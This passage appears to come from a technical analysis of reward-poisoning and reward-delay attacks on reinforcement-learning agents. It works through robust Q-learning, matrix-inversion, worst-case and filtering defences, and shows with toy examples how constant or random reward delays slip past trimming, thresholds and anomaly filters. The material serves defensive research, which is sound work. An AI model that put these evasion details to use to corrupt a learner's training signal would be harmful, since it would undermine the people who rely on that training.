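A finding that a task can be attacked by poisoning rewards doesn't carry over to delay either. In the one-state task, a poisoner who wants the learner to prefer B can leave B's reward at 0 and change the reward to $-1$ whenever the learner takes A. A delay attacker can't deliver a reward below 0, so the most it can do by withholding A's rewards is make the two actions tie. To make B look better, it has to deliver some of the 1s earned from A when the learner takes B, and these run short once the learner rarely takes A.

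### How robust Q-learning works

A defence can also change how the learner uses its rewards. In three papers, Maity and Mitra develop a Q-learner that doesn't trust any single reward. The 2025 version from Maity and Mitra, which extends Maity and Mitra's original of 2024, works as follows:

1. The learner keeps a separate list of all the rewards it has received for each pair of state and action.
2. When it takes an action, it adds the new reward to that pair's list and computes a trimmed mean, an average that limits the influence of extreme values.
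3. If the size of the trimmed mean exceeds a threshold, the learner discards it. The 2024 version uses the threshold value in its place, and the 2025 version uses zero.
4. The learner puts the result into the ordinary Q-learning update instead of the latest reward.

The threshold is there because the trimmed mean is accurate only with high probability, and one very inaccurate estimate could spread errors through the whole table. The threshold falls as the lists grow but always stays above the largest possible magnitude of a true mean reward.

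In the 2025 version, the threshold starts at zero, so the learner ignores all rewards until it has visited every state-action pair often enough. For a task with 250 equally common pairs and 95% confidence over a million steps, the formula gives a wait of about 340,000 steps.

To set this up, the learner needs to know the corruption fraction $\varepsilon$, or an upper limit on it, and how often it visits the rarest state-action pair. A variant of the 2025 method doesn't require knowing in advance how large or variable the rewards are. Its threshold grows as a power of time, so it eventually exceeds any fixed bound.

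### One trimmed mean, worked through

Suppose an action pays 0, 1 or 2, with an average of 1, and an attacker has replaced one of twenty rewards with −10,000. The learner splits its list into two halves:

- First half: 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2
- Second half: 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, −10,000

The ordinary average of all twenty rewards is −499. The trimmed mean uses the first half only to set cutoffs. With a trimming share of 20%, the cutoffs are the second and eighth smallest values, 0 and 2. The learner then moves any reward in the second half that falls outside this range to the nearest cutoff. The −10,000 becomes 0, and the second half then averages 1, which is correct.

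The formula for the trimming share is more demanding than this example. In the 2024 paper it is

$$8\varepsilon + \frac{24 \ln(4/p)}{M},$$

where $M$ is the number of rewards in the list and $p$ is the acceptable chance of failure. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $p = 0.01$, the list must hold about 1,200 rewards before the share falls to 20%.

The share also has to stay below one half, or the lower cutoff would exceed the upper one. The 2024 guarantee therefore requires $\varepsilon$ below 1/16, although Maity and Mitra define their corruption model for any $\varepsilon$ below 1/2. The later papers raise $\varepsilon$ by half before using the formula, in case chance produces more false rewards than expected, which lowers the limit to 1/24, or about 4%.

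### How accurate is it?

Write $\lambda$ for the share of steps that the learner spends on its least-visited pair, and $\sigma$ for a bound on the size and spread of the rewards. Leaving out constants, logarithms and a small term for the starting values, the 2025 theorem says that with high probability the largest error in the table after $T$ steps is at most about

$$\frac{\sigma}{\lambda^{3/2}(1-\gamma)^{5/2}} \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt{T}} \;+\; \frac{\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon}}{\lambda(1-\gamma)}.$$

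The first term shrinks with more training, at the same rate in $T$ as for Q-learning without an attack. The second term does not shrink, but it depends on how many rewards are false, not on how large the false ones are.

No method can remove the second term entirely. Maity and Mitra prove that for any method, some task and attack make the error at least a constant times $\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon}/(1-\gamma)$ with probability at least 1/4. The proof builds two tasks that look the same to the learner.

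A simple example is a pair of tasks with one action each. In the first task, the action really gives a reward of 10 on 1% of tries and 0 otherwise, so its average reward is 0.1. In the second, it always gives 0, but an attacker changes the reward to 10 on 1% of tries. The learner sees the same data in both tasks, so it can't tell whether the 10s are real, even though with $\gamma = 0.9$ the action's true value is 1 in the first task and 0 in the second.

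This argument holds only if an action's rewards vary. If an action always earns the same reward and fewer than half of its recorded rewards are false, the median of the list equals the true reward, and the second term disappears.

The second term of the 2025 bound contains a factor of $1/\lambda$ that the lower bound does not. In a task with 250 equally common pairs, this factor makes the bound 250 times larger. Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching*, remove it by updating less often. The learner divides training into long batches. During each batch it freezes the Q-table and collects rewards and next states, then at the end it computes robust averages for every pair and updates the whole table once. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a million steps, the theorem uses 277 batches. The second term falls to about $\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon}/(1-\gamma)$,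 which matches the lower bound.

The batched version also tolerates false next states. The values of next states lie within known limits, which the learner can use as cutoffs. As a result, the error from false states grows in proportion to their frequency instead of the square root of their frequency.

### Experiments with false rewards

In the main 2025 experiment, the environment had 25 states and 10 actions, with average rewards between 0 and 10. The attacker subtracted 10,000 from up to 1% of the rewards. Even at the lowest rate, 0.1%, this lowers the average recorded reward by 10, which equals the full range of the true averages. Ordinary Q-learning made large errors, while the robust version's estimates, averaged over 100 runs, stayed near the correct values.

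Maity and Mitra also tried three standard small games. In FrozenLake, the learner crosses a grid and earns 1 at the goal. The attacker corrupted only that reward, replacing it with a large negative number on 10%, 20% or 30% of successes. The robust learner again stayed much closer to the best policy. (The published formula for the cutoffs doesn't work at rates this high, so the program presumably trimmed less than the formula prescribes.)

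Of these tests, FrozenLake is the most like a delay attack, because the false rewards fall on the few actions that earn anything. But at least 70% of the rewards at the goal were genuine and attached to the right action, whereas a constant delay can reduce that share to zero.

### The same method with late rewards

The batching paper attributes its better bound to the fact that the adversary "can only control what to inject, but not when". Rewards are corrupted at random, so roughly the same proportion of each pair's rewards are false. The 2024 model lets the attacker choose when to inject false rewards, but since the learner samples every pair at each iteration, they still make up at most a share $\varepsilon$ of any pair's list. A delay attacker, by contrast, can't invent a reward, but it can choose when each one arrives, and therefore which pairs get the wrong ones.

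Suppose a robot drives round a loop of 100 steps and earns a reward of 1 at one point and 0 everywhere else. The learner keeps a list of rewards for each point and trims 20% from each end.

| How rewards arrive | Wrong records overall | Wrong records at the rewarding point | Trimmed mean there |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 0% | 0% | 1 |
| All eight steps late | 2% | 100% | 0 |
| Random pick from the latest eight | 1.75% | 87.5% | 0 |

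Overall, fewer records are wrong than the 4% limit allows. But with a constant delay, the list at the rewarding point contains only 0s, and the list eight steps later contains only 1s. Neither list has an outlier, so trimming can't correct the wrong averages, and the learner becomes more confident in both as the lists grow. As in the lamp example, whether this leads to bad choices depends on what the learner can tell from the later states.

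With random delivery, trimming makes things worse. The reward of 1 appears on an eighth of the visits to each of eight neighbouring points. The ordinary average at each of these points would be 0.125, which would still show roughly where the reward is. Trimming 20% from each end sets both cutoffs to 0 and turns every 1 into a 0, leaving the learner with no reward anywhere on the loop.

The threshold doesn't help either. An average of late rewards lies between the smallest and largest genuine rewards, so when the rewards aren't noisy, it can never exceed a threshold above the largest true mean.

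In the four-state task, a one-step delay made the wrong action look better by 2.1. Two thirds of the rewards recorded in state 4 are 5s and the rest are 0s, so trimming 20% from each end leaves the average at 10/3 and the mistake at 2.1. The median protects a learner when most records are right, but most are wrong here. It is 5 in state 4 and 1 in state 3, so using it increases the mistake to $0.9 \times (5-1) = 3.6$.

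The median does well in one case, the one-state task with random delivery from the latest eight rewards and a learner that chooses actions by coin toss. There, 56% of A's records are 1s and 56% of B's are 0s, so the medians are 1 and 0. The learner then recovers the true values of 10 and 9, where ordinary averages gave 5.63 and 5.5. It would need about 250 tries of each action before the majorities were clear. But if the learner takes A on 95% of steps, 83% of B's records are 1s, so the median for B is 1 instead of 0.

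Robust Q-learning's assumptions fit ordinary faults that are rare and random, such as a network that delivers one reward in a hundred late, but the method adds little over ordinary Q-learning in that case. If 1% of each state-action pair's records are wrong and all rewards lie between 0 and 1, each average is off by at most 0.01, and with $\gamma = 0.9$ each Q-value is off by at most 0.1. The robust method is mainly useful against huge false rewards, which a delay attacker cannot produce.

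Robust Q-learning is also hard to apply to Atari games, because it needs a list of rewards for each state and action, and the same screen may never come up twice. Maity and Mitra leave neural-network learners to future work, so the method can't yet protect the kind of learner that Sarkar and colleagues attacked.

### Undoing the noise

Some defences try to reverse the corruption instead of limiting it. Wang, Liu and Li (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, assume that the learner receives each true reward through a noisy channel. A matrix lists the probability that each true reward appears as each possible recorded one. Given this matrix, the learner can invert it to compute corrected rewards that equal the true ones on average. In tests on five Atari games, this raised the average score of PPO, a widely used training method, by 84.6% when 10% of the rewards were wrong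 and by 80.8% when 30% were.

In the one-state task with random delivery and coin tosses, a true 1 appears as a 1 with probability 0.5625, and a true 0 appears as a 1 with probability 0.4375. Inverting the matrix of these probabilities corrects a recorded 1 to 4.5 and a recorded 0 to −3.5. A's average is then $0.5625 \times 4.5 - 0.4375 \times 3.5 = 1$, and B's is 0, which match their true rewards. However, the corrected rewards are eight times as far apart as the originals, so single updates become much noisier.

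The method fails when the delay is constant. With a one-step delay and coin tosses, a true 1 and a true 0 are each recorded as a 1 half the time. The matrix then has no inverse, because the recorded rewards contain no information about which action produced them.

If an attacker always swapped the two rewards, the matrix would be easy to invert, but the learner would have to estimate it first. Wang and colleagues estimate it by treating the most common recorded reward for each state and action as the true one. With every reward swapped, the most common one would always be false, so the learner would conclude that there was no noise.

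The matrix also has to be the same in every state. Under delay, the reward recorded in a state depends on where the learner has just been and what it did there, so the matrix would differ between states and change whenever the policy changed.

### Planning for the worst

In *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021) assume that the attacker makes the smallest change to the rewards that puts its target policy ahead of all others by a set margin. Such an attack leaves a trace, because some rival policies end up behind by exactly that margin. The defender considers every set of true rewards that the attack could have turned into the observed ones, and picks the policy that does best in the worst case. Banihashem and colleagues prove a lower bound on this policy's performance under the true rewards.

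A constant delay has no target policy, and even a targeted delay attacker can't keep its changes to the minimum, because it can only use the rewards in the reward store. The trace the defence relies on may therefore be missing, and the true rewards may not be among those the defender considers.

The defence could be adapted to delay by considering every set of rewards that could have produced the records through delays of at most δ steps. In the one-state task with a one-step delay and actions chosen by coin toss, the recorded rewards for A and B both average 0.5. These averages fit a task in which A gives 1 and B gives 0 as well as they fit the reverse. The best worst-case policy is to keep tossing a coin, which averages 0.5 per step in either task. This is safe, but the learner still can't tell which action is better. It would do better to record the order of the rewards as well as their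 averages, because it could then distinguish A from B by repeating each action in blocks.

### Comparing environments and filtering anomalies

*Multi-Environment Training Against Reward Poisoning Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bouhaddi and Adi, 2023) proposes training the learner in several environments and using the variance of the rewards to detect manipulation. This could expose a delay if at least one environment were free of it. An ordinary simulator returns every reward on time, so a designer could compare the average reward for each state and action in the simulator with the average on the real robot. In the one-state task, A would average 1 in the simulator and 0.5 on a robot whose rewards came one step late. If the same delayed software supplied the rewards in every environment, the averages would match and the delay would go undetected. A mismatch could also have a cause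 other than delay, since simulators are never exact.

*Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS*, the wireless-network paper whose attacker reverses or shrinks rewards, also proposes a defence light enough to run during operation. The defence clips rewards to a fixed range and filters out statistical anomalies. In the paper's simulations, the network with this defence keeps performing well under the attack.

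Clipping has no effect on late rewards because they are already in the normal range. Filtering could do harm when rewards are rare. On the 100-step loop, the average reward is 0.01 and the standard deviation is about 0.1, so the single reward of 1 is about ten standard deviations above the average. A filter that rejected everything more than three standard deviations from the average would discard every 1, late or on time, and keep the 0s that the delay had put in their place.
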